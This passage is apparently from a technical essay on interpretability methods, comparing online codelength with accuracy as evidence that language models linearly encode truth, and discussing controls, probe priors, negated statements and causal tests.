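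The accuracy at which the curve flattens also affects the code length. If a probe assigns 70% probability to each of its answers and is right 70% of the time, its code uses 0.88 bits per label, hardly fewer than the uniform code's 1 bit. Such a probe may learn quickly because, as with layer C, there isn't much for it to learn. The test examples here also came from different tasks than the training examples, while the online code predicts labels from the same collection it trains on. Accuracy was higher in that setting, with logistic regression averaging 79.1% when its training data came from all the datasets.

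Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (*Correctness Is a Direction*, 2026) used 50 multiple-choice questions to find a direction in activation space. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and then averaged these differences. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose activation lay furthest along the direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this method scored 61.1% with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while choosing the option the model gave the highest probability scored 41.0%. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 66.5% and 44.4%.

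Armstrong and colleagues then trained logistic regression on the same activations. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the averaged direction's for all five models on both ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. They conclude that the average captures all the discriminative information available from 50 examples, but the comparison supports only the narrower claim that logistic regression found no more than the average did. Both methods are linear, and 50 questions with four options each gave logistic regression only 200 data points in 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions. A better prior or a different type of probe might have done more with the same labels.

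Doubling the calibration set from 50 to 100 questions didn't help. Qwen-2.5-1.5B stayed at 60.6%, and Gemma-2-2B went from 67.8% to 65.6%, which could easily be noise with 500 test questions. Armstrong and colleagues say that the direction saturates at about 50 examples, but comparing 50 with 100 can't show where the curve flattened, which might have been at 10. Each type of task also needs its own labels, because directions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA were close to orthogonal in most of the models, and the ARC direction lowered accuracy on a sentence-completion test by 11 to 27 points.

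*Inside-Out* (2025) reports another flat section, further along the curve. Its logistic probe, which predicts whether an answer to a factual question is correct, did about as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000. The questions covered four kinds of relation, and the test set shared no facts with the training set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a deception probe that earlier researchers built from one pair of activations, taken when the model answered "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?". The paper compares it with seven other linear probes for truth, lying or deception, and identifies the composition of the training data as the biggest difference between them. A detector can therefore be built with almost no labels, but its direction may represent something that merely accompanies truth in those few examples.

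These results make it plausible that linear truth probes get most of their accuracy from a few hundred labels or fewer, which would limit their surplus description length. If the loss curve never rises above one bit and is flat at $\varepsilon$ after $m$ labels, the surplus is at most $m(1-\varepsilon)$ bits, or about 106 bits for $m=200$ and $\varepsilon=0.469$. But the surplus accumulates on the steep part of the curve, and the studies mostly sampled the flat part. Training sets of 5, 10, 20 or 40 labels would be more informative. A flat accuracy curve also doesn't guarantee a flat loss curve, because a probe's probabilities can keep improving after its yes/no decisions have stopped changing.

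### Why an accuracy curve doesn't give the bits

Codelengths can't be computed from these published accuracies, since the four hypothetical probes with 90% accuracy took from 0.2 to 1.329 bits per label. If a probe gets a share $e$ of the labels wrong, each of those labels takes at least one bit, so the average loss is at least $e$ bits per label, but it has no upper limit at a given accuracy.

Assuming calibration narrows the range. For a calibrated probe with two possible labels, the average loss satisfies

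$$2e\;\le\;\ell\;\le\;-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

Two of those four probes have the lowest and highest code lengths possible for a calibrated probe at 90% accuracy, 0.2 and 0.469 bits per label. If a calibrated probe reaches 90% accuracy after 16 labels and stays there, its code for 1,024 labels could take anywhere from 218 to 489 bits, a compression of 4.7 to 2.1. This range is wider than the difference between the fast and slow probes in the first example.

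Calibration is a doubtful assumption for a probe with thousands of weights and a few dozen labels. Armstrong and colleagues' method produces scores rather than probabilities and, like the mass-mean formula, doesn't fit the scale of those scores to the labels. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correct answers scored 0.0255 on average and wrong ones −0.0084. If such scores were put into the logistic function without rescaling, the probabilities would be close to 50% and each label would take about one bit to encode.

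In this case, the published spread of the scores, about 0.048, allows a rough estimate of the code length. If the scores are normally distributed and the scale and threshold are fitted properly, each label takes about 0.75 bits, compared with 0.81 for a code that uses only the fact that one answer in four is correct. The direction therefore saves only 0.06 bits per label, even though it separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693 and raised multiple-choice accuracy by 20 percentage points. Comparing options within one question removes much of the variation between questions, but that variation remains when labels are coded individually.

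Researchers could avoid this guesswork by saving the probability that the probe assigns to each held-out label at every training size. Most already compute these probabilities to measure accuracy, and the logarithms give the learning curve in bits.

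## What codelength has separated that accuracy did not

Most of the evidence for preferring codelength to accuracy comes from experiments by Voita and Titov (2020). They probed ELMo for grammar and sentence meaning, and none of their labels concerned truth. Codelength led to different conclusions from accuracy in some of their comparisons but added little in others.

### Real tags and random tags

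Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each distinct word a fixed random tag. They used 45 possible tags, and their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for real parts of speech and the second is for random tags. The last column comes from the variational code, which removes units the probe doesn't need.

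| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Units left in the two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 33 and 49 / 214 and 137 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 55 and 35 / 272 and 260 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 75 and 41 / 308 and 481 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 1.7 times as long. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not. But accuracy seems correct too, because the random tags were easier to predict by the end of training. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and its random tag never changes either, so a probe can get nearly every random tag right by remembering one tag per word. Real tags also depend on context. "Run" can be a noun or a verb, and a layer-0 probe can't tell which. The code for the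 random tags was longer because it also included the bits needed to learn thousands of arbitrary pairings of words and tags.

With more data, the code for real tags could become longer than the code for random tags. Once a probe has learned a word's random tag, later occurrences of that word take almost no bits, but ambiguous words keep adding bits to the code for real tags.

At layers 1 and 2, the real tags have higher accuracy and shorter codes than the random tags. At layer 1, the accuracy gap is 5.6 points, and the code for random tags is 5.4 times as long. After pruning, the probes for random tags needed several times as many hidden units, which may explain the longer code.

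Voita and Titov then varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers and five widths from 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The online code for the real tags at that layer stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits, and accuracy on them was just as stable, at 93.5% to 93.7%. The code for the random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits, so the paper's description of codelength as stable across settings is true only of the real tags and of which code was shorter. A researcher who reports the gap between the two codelengths therefore still has to say which probe produced it.

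Codelength was more useful than accuracy for ranking layers 1 and 2. With one random seed, layer 1 had the higher accuracy (97.48% to 97.31%), and with another, layer 2 did (97.48% to 97.38%). Over five seeds, layer 1 always ranked first by codelength, by a clear margin. As Voita and Titov note, the true ranking is unknown, so the experiment can't show whether this consistent ranking was correct.

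### Trained and random encoders

A second set of experiments compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors (layer 0) but had random weights in the layers above. These are the results for layer 1, with the trained model first in each pair. I also give accuracy as an error rate, because a difference of a few percentage points near 100% accuracy can be a large relative change in errors.

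| Task | Accuracy (%) | Error rate multiplied by | Online code (kilobits) | Codelength multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 1.95 | 192 / 294 | 1.53 |
| Constituents (types of phrase) | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1.65 | 570 / 1,081 | 1.90 |
| Dependencies (grammatical links) | 94.0 / 90.3 | 1.62 | 74 / 106 | 1.43 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 1.30 | 27 / 35 | 1.30 |
| Semantic roles (who did what) | 91.9 / 84.4 | 1.93 | 212 / 365 | 1.72 |
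| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 1.31 | 51 / 65 | 1.27 |
| Relations | 75.2 / 69.1 | 1.25 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 1.34 |

Random weights lengthened the code on all seven tasks, but on four of them they raised the error rate by a larger factor than the codelength. Codelength therefore didn't separate trained from random encoders better than accuracy did. The gap in codelength was easier to see because accuracies close to 100% leave little room for a gap in percentage points.

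The choice of units also affects how codelength results are interpreted. For parts of speech, the codelength was 462 kilobits for layer 0, 294 for the random encoder and 192 for the trained encoder. The random encoder is closer to the trained one in kilobits but closer to layer 0 in compression (24.5, 38.5 and 58.8), which is the comparison Voita and Titov emphasise. Reporting both the bits and the compression ratio avoids this ambiguity.

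Pruning was less informative here than with random tags. For constituents, the probe kept 53 and 227 hidden units with the trained encoder and 57 and 235 with the random one, even though one codelength was nearly twice the other. A small pruned probe is therefore weak evidence that training created the structure the probe uses.

### A wide range of models with the same codelength

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) tested whether better language models also encode more grammar. One of their models was CoVe, which takes its word vectors from an English-to-German translation system. They removed more and more of its weights, retrained it each time, and compared its translation loss with its probing scores. Among the better versions, they found no significant relationship between loss and probing score on any of four tasks.

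Online codelengths for constituents were indistinguishable among models with translation losses from 1.9 to 2.5. This range was even wider than the one over which the ordinary probing score could not separate models. Across all the models, lower loss still went with shorter codes.

Codelength may not have missed a real difference here. Removing weights may have damaged translation without affecting information about phrases, and Nikoulina and colleagues never pruned one set of word embeddings that they probed. But the result is evidence against codelength being more sensitive in general. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2020), who compared models trained on different amounts of text and found the same trends with codelength as with ordinary probes.

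Nikoulina and colleagues used ordinary probing scores for most of their experiments. They argued that if two sets of vectors have the same dimension and the probes have the same capacity, a difference in scores should come from the vectors. Comparisons between layers of one model meet both conditions, so accuracy may be enough to rank layers for truth when the gaps are large. Codelength is more useful when accuracies are close, or when the researcher wants to know how many labels the probe needed.

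### What changes with truth labels

There appears to be no published codelength for truth labels. This is hard to establish, since a figure could be in an appendix, but studies of truth probes usually report accuracy, AUROC or calibration. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, for example, trains its probes to maximise classification accuracy. Researchers have applied the online code to other properties. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) used it in work on removing demographic information from text representations, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to highlighted explanations, as Sun and colleagues did.

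Voita and Titov's results may not carry over to truth experiments. Their part-of-speech data had nearly a thousand times as many labels as a typical truth dataset, and the same words recurred throughout, which made the control task's random tags learnable. Statements mostly don't recur, so shuffled truth labels can't produce the reversal seen at layer 0, where accuracy was higher on the control task but codelength was shorter on the real one.

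All ten of their probe settings also had hidden layers, whereas most truth probes are linear. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe had much higher selectivity than the large multilayer one, so codelength has less room to improve on accuracy when the probe is linear.

Among the tasks tested, coreference is closest to truth in having two possible labels. The random encoder's code was 14 kilobits longer on 207,830 labels, or about 0.07 bits per label. At that rate, the difference on 1,000 truth labels would be only 67 bits, and reordering the statements could obscure part of it. A truth experiment therefore needs several orderings and controls that suit small datasets.

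### Shuffling labels, overall and within groups

The simplest control shuffles the truth labels among all the statements. Shuffled labels are like coin flips, so encoding $n$ of them takes at least $n$ bits on average. The minimum is slightly lower when exactly half the labels are true (about 5 bits lower for 1,024 labels), because the last labels can then be worked out from the totals. This control rules out memorisation and some programming errors as explanations for a short code. If the real labels also take about $n$ bits, the experiment has found no truth signal that this probe can learn from this many labels.

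Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is too weak a control when the proportion of true statements varies between groups. Suppose half of a dataset is about companies, with 80% of the statements true, and half is about chemical elements, with 20% true. The whole set is balanced, but a probe that recognises only the topic can encode the labels at 0.722 bits each, or 739 bits for 1,024 labels. After a full shuffle, the codelength rises to about 1,024 bits, and the 285-bit difference looks like a truth signal. Shuffling only within each topic preserves the two proportions, so the control codelength stays near 739 bits. The real labels would give evidence of more than topic only if their codelength were clearly below that of this control.

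*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shows how to run this control. Its probes predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run where the model must answer immediately. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 for the real labels and 0.552 for the shuffled ones, so differences in success rate between positions explain little of the result.

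Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, shows how label frequencies can mislead. He trained multilayer probes to predict the word that a task called for, such as the colour of an object. On the colour task, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but the probes were relying on some colours being common. Using a control based on Hewitt and Liang's, he rejected six such results.

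The chain-of-thought study's control probes use the weight penalty that suited the real labels, which would be a problem in a codelength experiment. A penalty that is too weak for shuffled labels could make the control probe overconfident. Overconfidence does little harm to AUROC, but it could push the control code far above $n$ bits and make the real code look better than it is. Alice and Bob should tune the control's penalty separately. If the fully shuffled code still exceeds $n$ bits, the fair comparison for the real labels is $n$.

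### Random labels for whatever recurs

Hewitt and Liang's control can be adapted to a dataset that states each fact in several wordings by assigning random labels to facts instead of words. Every wording of a fact gets the same random label, so the probe can compress the labels only by recognising facts it has seen before. With four wordings of each of 256 facts, the 1,024 labels contain only 256 bits of randomness, and a probe that recognised every fact could approach a compression of 4. A compression of 3.46 on the real labels could therefore come from memorisation alone.

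The codelength for the random labels measures how much the probe can compress labels by recognising repeated facts. If it is close to the codelength for the real labels, the experiment can't distinguish a truth signal from recognition of repeated facts. If it stays near $n$ while the codelength for the real labels is short, memorisation is an unlikely explanation. This control works only if each fact appears in several blocks and the real labels are coded in the same order as the random ones.

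Marks and Tegmark's city statements need a different version of the control, because each city has one true and one false statement, and giving both the same random label would break that pattern. A coin flip for each city could instead decide which of its two statements is labelled true. This keeps the labels balanced and opposite within each pair, and removes only their link to geography. If a probe's code is as short for these labels as for the real ones, it provides no evidence that the activations encode where cities are.

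The chain-of-thought study's other control, which assigned one random label to each position, is a close parallel. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B averaged an AUROC of 0.615 on this control, so they could recover some information about position, but much less than they needed to match the real result. On causal judgement questions, one of the 25 tasks, Qwen 2.5 7B's probe failed, with an AUROC of 0.524, slightly below its control's.

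### An untrained model

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that even an untrained network preserves the statement in its activations. Comparing codelengths for the same architecture before and after training directly tests whether training made truth easier to extract. This comparison rules out explanations based on the architecture, tokenization, or the probe's ability to learn from a random mixture of the words. If the two codes are equally long, the activations provide no evidence that training produced a truth signal.

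Voita and Titov's random encoder keeps the trained word vectors, which makes it a stricter baseline than a fully random network because those vectors may already contain facts about words. But it isn't always the strongest baseline. The coreference labels took 65 kilobits to encode with the random encoder and 60 with the word vectors alone (layer 0), contrary to Voita and Titov's statement that both codes favour the random encoder. A truth experiment should therefore include the word vectors as a separate baseline. The vector at the final full stop is unsuitable because at layer 0 it is essentially the same for every statement. Averaging the vectors of all the words gives a usable input, although it discards their order.

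The activations also need a common scale. Trained and untrained networks can produce activations of very different sizes, so the same weight penalty can restrict one probe more than the other. Bob can standardise both sets before he receives the first label.

The number comparisons would be a good check on this control. Their wording is enough to solve them, so an untrained network that preserves the number words and their positions might also have a fairly short code. The city statements should show a larger gap between the trained and untrained networks, because matching a new city to its country requires knowledge from training. Measuring codelength at intermediate checkpoints could also show when truth becomes easier for a probe to learn. Nikoulina and colleagues found that probes for grammar reached their best scores early in the training of the language model RoBERTa, while probes for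 named entities and semantic roles kept improving.

### A classifier that sees only the text

The last control gives Bob the words of each statement instead of the activations. The researcher trains a classifier on word counts or short runs of letters, using the same order and blocks as for the probe, and adds up the bits. If its code is as short as the probe's, the wording is enough to explain the result. Garg's text-only classifiers succeeded on the two number datasets, so short codes for activations there would be poor evidence of a truth signal.

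*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* illustrates why a control with shuffled labels can't replace one based on the text. Its probes predict features of a described situation, such as whether someone acted intentionally. For all five models, the probes beat the shuffled-label control, which stayed near chance. The researchers also trained a classifier on the text of each scenario, using word counts weighted toward rarer words. They report that the probes beat this classifier across most layers for only three of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Using only the shuffled-label control would have overstated the evidence for the two smallest models.

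For a fair comparison, the text classifier needs a penalty tuned for its own inputs. It should not use vectors from another language model, because that model may have learned the same facts, and the classifier beating the activation probe would then not show that wording explains the result.

If the labels take 420 bits to encode with the text classifier and 296 with the activation probe, the 124-bit difference doesn't isolate what the activations add to the wording, because the probe may be using some of the same clues as the text classifier. To measure what they add, Alice and Bob can start from the text classifier's prediction for each statement and train the activation probe only to correct it. During training, the text predictions have to come from classifiers that weren't trained on the label in question, or they will look more reliable than they are. If the corrected code is no shorter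 than 420 bits, the probe has found nothing useful beyond the wording. If it is much shorter, the activations contain something that the text classifier didn't capture, which could be truth or a property that usually accompanies it, such as plausibility.

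## Whether a short code shows that truth is linearly present

Researchers can mean at least four things when they say that a model represents truth linearly, and a probe experiment may support one without supporting the others.

- Truth is *decodable* if some weighted sum of the activations separates true statements from false ones, including statements outside the training set.
- Truth is *cheap* to decode if a probe can find such a sum from few labels, or if its weights take few bits to describe.
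- Truth is *prominent* if the activations vary strongly along the direction that separates true from false.
- The direction is *causal* if the model's output depends on where an activation lies along it.

Held-out accuracy measures how well a probe can decode truth from the activations, while codelength measures how many bits it takes to encode the truth labels given the activations, using a particular probe family and prior. Codelength also depends on how prominent truth is in the activations, because a probe needs larger weights to read small differences. Neither measure shows whether the direction the probe finds affects the model's behavior, since the researcher fits the probe to copies of the activations and changes nothing inside the model.

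### The argument for codelength

The case for codelength as the better evidence rests on four premises:

1. The accuracy of an unregularised linear probe is the same after any invertible linear change of the activations.
2. Such a change can stretch or shrink the truth direction relative to the others, which makes truth more or less prominent.
3. Codelength under a fixed prior is not the same after such a change.
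4. Other things being equal, a more prominent truth direction gives a shorter code.

If all four hold, codelength reflects a form of linear presence that accuracy misses.

An invertible linear change multiplies every activation $x$ by the same matrix $A$, and multiplying by $A^{-1}$ undoes it. The first premise follows from

$$w\cdot x = (A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ax).$$

For every linear probe on the old activations, there is a matching linear probe on the new ones that gives each statement the same probability. If the training loss has a single minimum, training finds the matching probe, so accuracy, AUROC and loss do not change.

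Truth probes often fail that condition, because many directions fit a small training set perfectly. Logistic regression then tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, as Marks and Tegmark note, and $A$ can change which boundary that is. The accuracy of a real truth probe therefore depends partly on geometry, as does that of the plain mass-mean probe. But in the corrected version of the mass-mean probe, $\sigma(\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x)$, $A$ cancels out if $\Sigma$ is invertible.

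For the third premise, suppose Alice and Bob give each weight of a probe $v$ on the new activations an independent Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma$. Since $v\cdot(Ax)=(A^\top v)\cdot x$, this is the same as using the old activations with the prior

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\sigma^2A^\top A).$$

If $A$ shrinks the truth direction tenfold, typical weights along that direction are ten times smaller under the new prior. In the earlier example, shrinking it this much raised the bits for the mean weights from 3.5 to 348 without changing any prediction. Alice could use fewer bits for the weights by accepting less confident predictions, but the labels would then take more.

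This derivation also shows that codelength is sensitive to $A$ because of the prior, not because it counts bits. If an online code used unregularised probes with unique best fits, $A$ would change neither its codelength nor the probes' accuracy. With a penalty on the weights, accuracy depends on $A$ too. Codelength still has an advantage over the accuracy of the same penalised probe, because it also reflects the probe's confidence and its performance at every earlier training size, but this advantage is smaller than the four premises suggest.

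### The objection from scale and priors

The equation for the prior implies that a change in the activations has exactly the same effect on the codelength as a change in the prior, so a short code might reflect a convenient choice of units instead of anything about the model.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found this problem with image models. They used linear regression to predict the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from the features of the vision model DINOv3 and an untrained copy of it. With the same weight penalty for both networks, the average $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that the prediction explains, was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the untrained one. The untrained features varied less, so the penalty restricted their weights more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation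 raised the untrained network's $R^2$ to 0.66, which shows that a large part of the apparent effect of training had come from the scale of the features.

The usual reply is to fix a normalisation before seeing the labels and report the codelength under several priors. Dividing all the activations by one number, so that their average variance per entry is 1, removes the effect of the choice of units and preserves the relative variances of the directions. Standardising each entry separately changes some of these relative variances. Whitening removes the differences entirely by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance.

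Whitening fails completely when there are fewer statements than dimensions. If Bob whitens 1,024 activations in general position in 4,096 dimensions, all the statements end up equally far from one another. A linear probe with a Gaussian prior then gives the same prediction for every statement outside its training set, and each label takes about one bit to encode, however clearly the original activations separated true statements from false ones. Researchers can avoid this by whitening only a few leading principal components, but they then have to justify how many they chose.

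With the normalisation fixed, a researcher might report the codelength for prior widths of 0.1, 1 and 10. If one layer has the shorter code at all three widths, the ranking doesn't depend on which of them is used. If the ranking changes, the result depends on the prior as much as on the layers. Immer and colleagues tune the penalty separately for each representation, which fits the width to the labels and corrects for overall scale. Fitting a separate width for every direction would correct for relative scale too, and the codelength would no longer depend on prominence.

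One can also doubt whether this extra geometry is worth measuring. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, and tested whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data. The ordinary cosine of the angle explained 56% of the variation in AUROC, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations explained 98%.

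Unlike the ordinary cosine, the weighted cosine stays the same after any invertible linear change to the activations. Ying and colleagues' activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so the ordinary cosine included thousands of directions along which the activations barely vary. A Gaussian prior discourages large weights in those directions, so they should distort codelength less. Still, the result is a reason to check that differences in codelength predict something, such as transfer to new topics, before counting codelength's dependence on geometry as an advantage.

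### Linear codes against multilayer codes

A more direct test of linearity is to encode the same labels in the same order twice, once with linear probes and once with multilayer probes, and compare the total code lengths. Both runs use the same blocks and normalisation, but each probe family needs its own penalty.

The closest evidence about truth comes from Aiersilan's study of three quantised models (models stored at reduced numerical precision), where linear and multilayer probes had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other. However, the multilayer probe had few training examples and received only about 90 updates, from 30 passes in batches of 128, so it may not have trained enough to learn a nonlinear boundary.

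AUROC also ignores the threshold and the confidence of the predictions, both of which affect codelength. On the synthetic benchmark, the multilayer probe had nearly the same AUROC as the linear probe but was more accurate, so it could well have the shorter code for new labels too. Fitting the linear probe's threshold and scale properly would probably remove much of the difference.

A short code from a multilayer probe is not, by itself, evidence that truth is linearly present. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output layer with a multilayer network. That network was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. The answers would therefore have a short code with a multilayer probe but a long one with a linear probe.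 In other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

Saurez and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect linear structure. They prove that any feature read through a linear map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context, and transformers pass much of their information through such maps. But their definition of such a feature requires that a linear map can recover it, so the theorem can't establish that truth is one of these features.

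A win for the linear family can mislead too, because a smaller family needs fewer labels. In this invented example, the true boundary bends.

| Labels sent | Linear, bits per label in latest block | Linear, total bits | Multilayer, bits per label in latest block | Multilayer, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.70 | 103.2 | 0.95 | 124.8 |
| 256 | 0.60 | 180.0 | 0.80 | 227.2 |
| 512 | 0.55 | 320.8 | 0.50 | 355.2 |
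| 1,024 | 0.55 | 602.4 | 0.25 | 483.2 |

With 512 labels, the linear code is 34 bits shorter than the multilayer code, but with 1,024 labels, the multilayer code is 119 bits shorter. For Bayesian codes, a difference of $k$ bits multiplies the odds between two families by $2^k$, so 34 bits would favour the linear family by more than ten billion to one. These odds compare two complete ways of learning, including their priors. The linear one is better at predicting the first 512 labels, but that doesn't show that the boundary is straight.

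As with layers C and D, the multilayer probe's loss per label falls below the linear probe's before its total code length does, and at 512 labels it already uses fewer bits per label. A shorter total code for the linear probe is better evidence that truth is linearly present if the multilayer probe has no such lead and both learning curves are flat.

A linear probe can come out best even when there is nothing to learn. It always did on Immer and colleagues' random vectors, because it was the simplest way to predict the most common label. This result is therefore meaningful only when the linear code is also clearly shorter than the uniform code and the controls from the previous section.

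Artificial labels can show whether a dataset is large enough for a comparison of linear and multilayer code lengths to detect a nonlinear boundary. For example, a researcher could label each statement by whether its activation's first two principal component scores have the same sign. No linear probe can learn this rule well if the four sign combinations are about equally common. If the multilayer code for these labels is still no shorter than the linear one, the dataset is too small to detect even this simple nonlinear rule, and a shorter linear code for the truth labels is weak evidence that their boundary is linear.

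The size of the difference in code length matters as well as its sign. If 1,024 labels take 300 bits with linear probes and 280 with multilayer probes, the linear probes save 724 bits over a code of one bit per label, and the multilayer probes save 744. Reporting only that the multilayer code is shorter would be misleading, because most of what the probes can learn about truth is linear.

### Random features and prominent directions

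Kutluozen and colleagues argue that linear decoding is weak evidence of how a network organises its features. A layer with random weights computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target, so a linear probe can succeed on untrained features.

They propose three tests that a network should pass if the chosen factors really dominate its features:

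- *Reverse predictivity* measures how well the factors predict the features, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the factors from the features.
- *Spectral concentration* measures how far the leading principal components are linear functions of the factors.
- *Out-of-distribution generalisation* measures whether a probe trained under one condition works under another, such as a different drawing style.

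In a simulation, two hidden coordinates passed through a fixed random map and then a small network. A linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from about 100 random features, as it did from a trained network. Reverse predictivity distinguished the two, because its $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2 for the random networks. Two trained networks of width 1,024 both had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000, but reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 for the one trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.78 for the one trained without it.

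In the second comparison, Kutluozen and colleagues expected the penalty to help because reading a coordinate from a direction with little variance takes large output weights. A Gaussian prior on a probe's weights also penalises large weights, so the probe's codelength might be shorter for the network with a reverse $R^2$ of 0.99, even though the forward scores are equal. This remains a prediction, because Kutluozen and colleagues didn't measure codelength and used only vision models in their experiments outside the simulation.

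Codelength might also distinguish trained features from random ones. The theorem about random features guarantees that a good weighted sum exists, but it doesn't limit how many labels it takes to find it. With random features for the city statements, Bob would still have to learn the geography from the labels, as with the lookup probe.

Reverse predictivity is easy to compute for truth. With balanced labels, it equals

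$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=\frac{\|\mu^+-\mu^-\|^2}{4\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)},$$

where $\mu^+-\mu^-$ is the mass-mean direction and the trace is the total variance of the activations. A single label can't explain more of the variance than the first principal component does, so Kutluozen and colleagues recommend comparing the score with that ceiling. A low score is compatible with a short code. If a researcher adds statements on many new topics, the total variance may grow and the score fall, even if true and false statements stay just as far apart.

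Prominence and decodability also moved in opposite directions in their vision models. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model they tested, forward $R^2$ rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Low scores on the three tests rule out the claim that the chosen factors dominate the features, but high scores don't prove it. A network with a low score may still contain the information, because a factor encoded along a curve also scores low.

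### Affirmative and negated statements

Negation is a hard case for any claim about a single truth direction. *Truth is Universal* describes the activation of a statement on topic $i$ by

$$a\approx\mu_i+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both types. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false across both types with an AUROC of 0.98.

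A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly $t_A=t_G+t_P$. Its code for affirmative labels can be short and its accuracy high, but neither result carries over to negated statements. Suppose $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular and the probe assigns the correct label a probability of 90% for the average affirmative statement. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, the correct label for the average negated statement gets 50% and takes one bit. If $t_P$ is twice as long as $t_G$, the correct label gets only 21% and takes 2.2 bits, so Alice would use fewer bits if she ignored the activations. Codelength penalises these confident mistakes only if the dataset includes negated statements.

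The two-dimensional description does not settle whether the model has a general truth direction. For negated statements, the direction from false to true is $t_N=t_G-t_P$, so $t_G$ is the average of $t_A$ and $t_N$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular and equally long, then $t_A$ and $t_N$ are perpendicular too. The same activations then fit both "one general direction and one polarity-sensitive direction" and "two unrelated directions, one for each type of statement". In LLaMA3-8B, $t_A$ separates true from false negated statements poorly, which suggests that the model is close to this case.

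One linear probe can be accurate on both types under either description, because it can add the two directions together. A codelength comparison tells us a little more. Alice can send all the labels with one probe, or send each type with its own. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ have the same length and an angle $\phi$ between them, the bits for the mean weights satisfy

$$\frac{\text{one shared probe}}{\text{two separate probes}}=\frac{1}{1+\cos\phi}$$

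when all the probes are equally confident. The shared probe takes half as many bits if the directions coincide and more if they point in partly opposite directions. If they are perpendicular, the ratio is 1, so these bits can't settle which description is right either.

Better evidence for a general direction comes from statements outside the training set. A direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also separated true from false in statements joined by "and" or "or", and classifiers trained on English statements worked on German ones. *Truth is Universal* also found that adding these statement types produced no significant third dimension. However, that analysis used averages over only six topics, which can span at most six dimensions for affirmative statements alone and twelve for affirmative and negated statements together, so it could easily have missed smaller directions.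 After removing both $t_G$ and $t_P$, a linear probe could still separate true from false city statements, which suggests that some truth-related directions are specific to a topic. The paper claims only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

These two dimensions account for about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, which is a lot for two directions out of 4,096, but about 90% of the variance lies outside them.

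Later work suggests that the number of useful directions depends on the material. Ying and colleagues extracted five mutually perpendicular directions from Llama-3.3-70B that each had high accuracy across all the types of truth they combined. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that in small language models, a full linear probe's advantage over a single truth axis grows with the share of facts the model can't produce. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts, with failures when the model had to compute and store intermediate results. A short code for a dataset of simple facts is therefore weak evidence about truth in general.

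### Whether the model uses the direction

To test whether a direction is causal, researchers change an activation along it and measure the effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark trained three kinds of linear probe on the city statements and their negations, then shifted the activations of Spanish translation statements along each probe's direction. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 means it made the model treat false statements as true as confidently as it treats true ones, or the reverse. Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without using truth labels.

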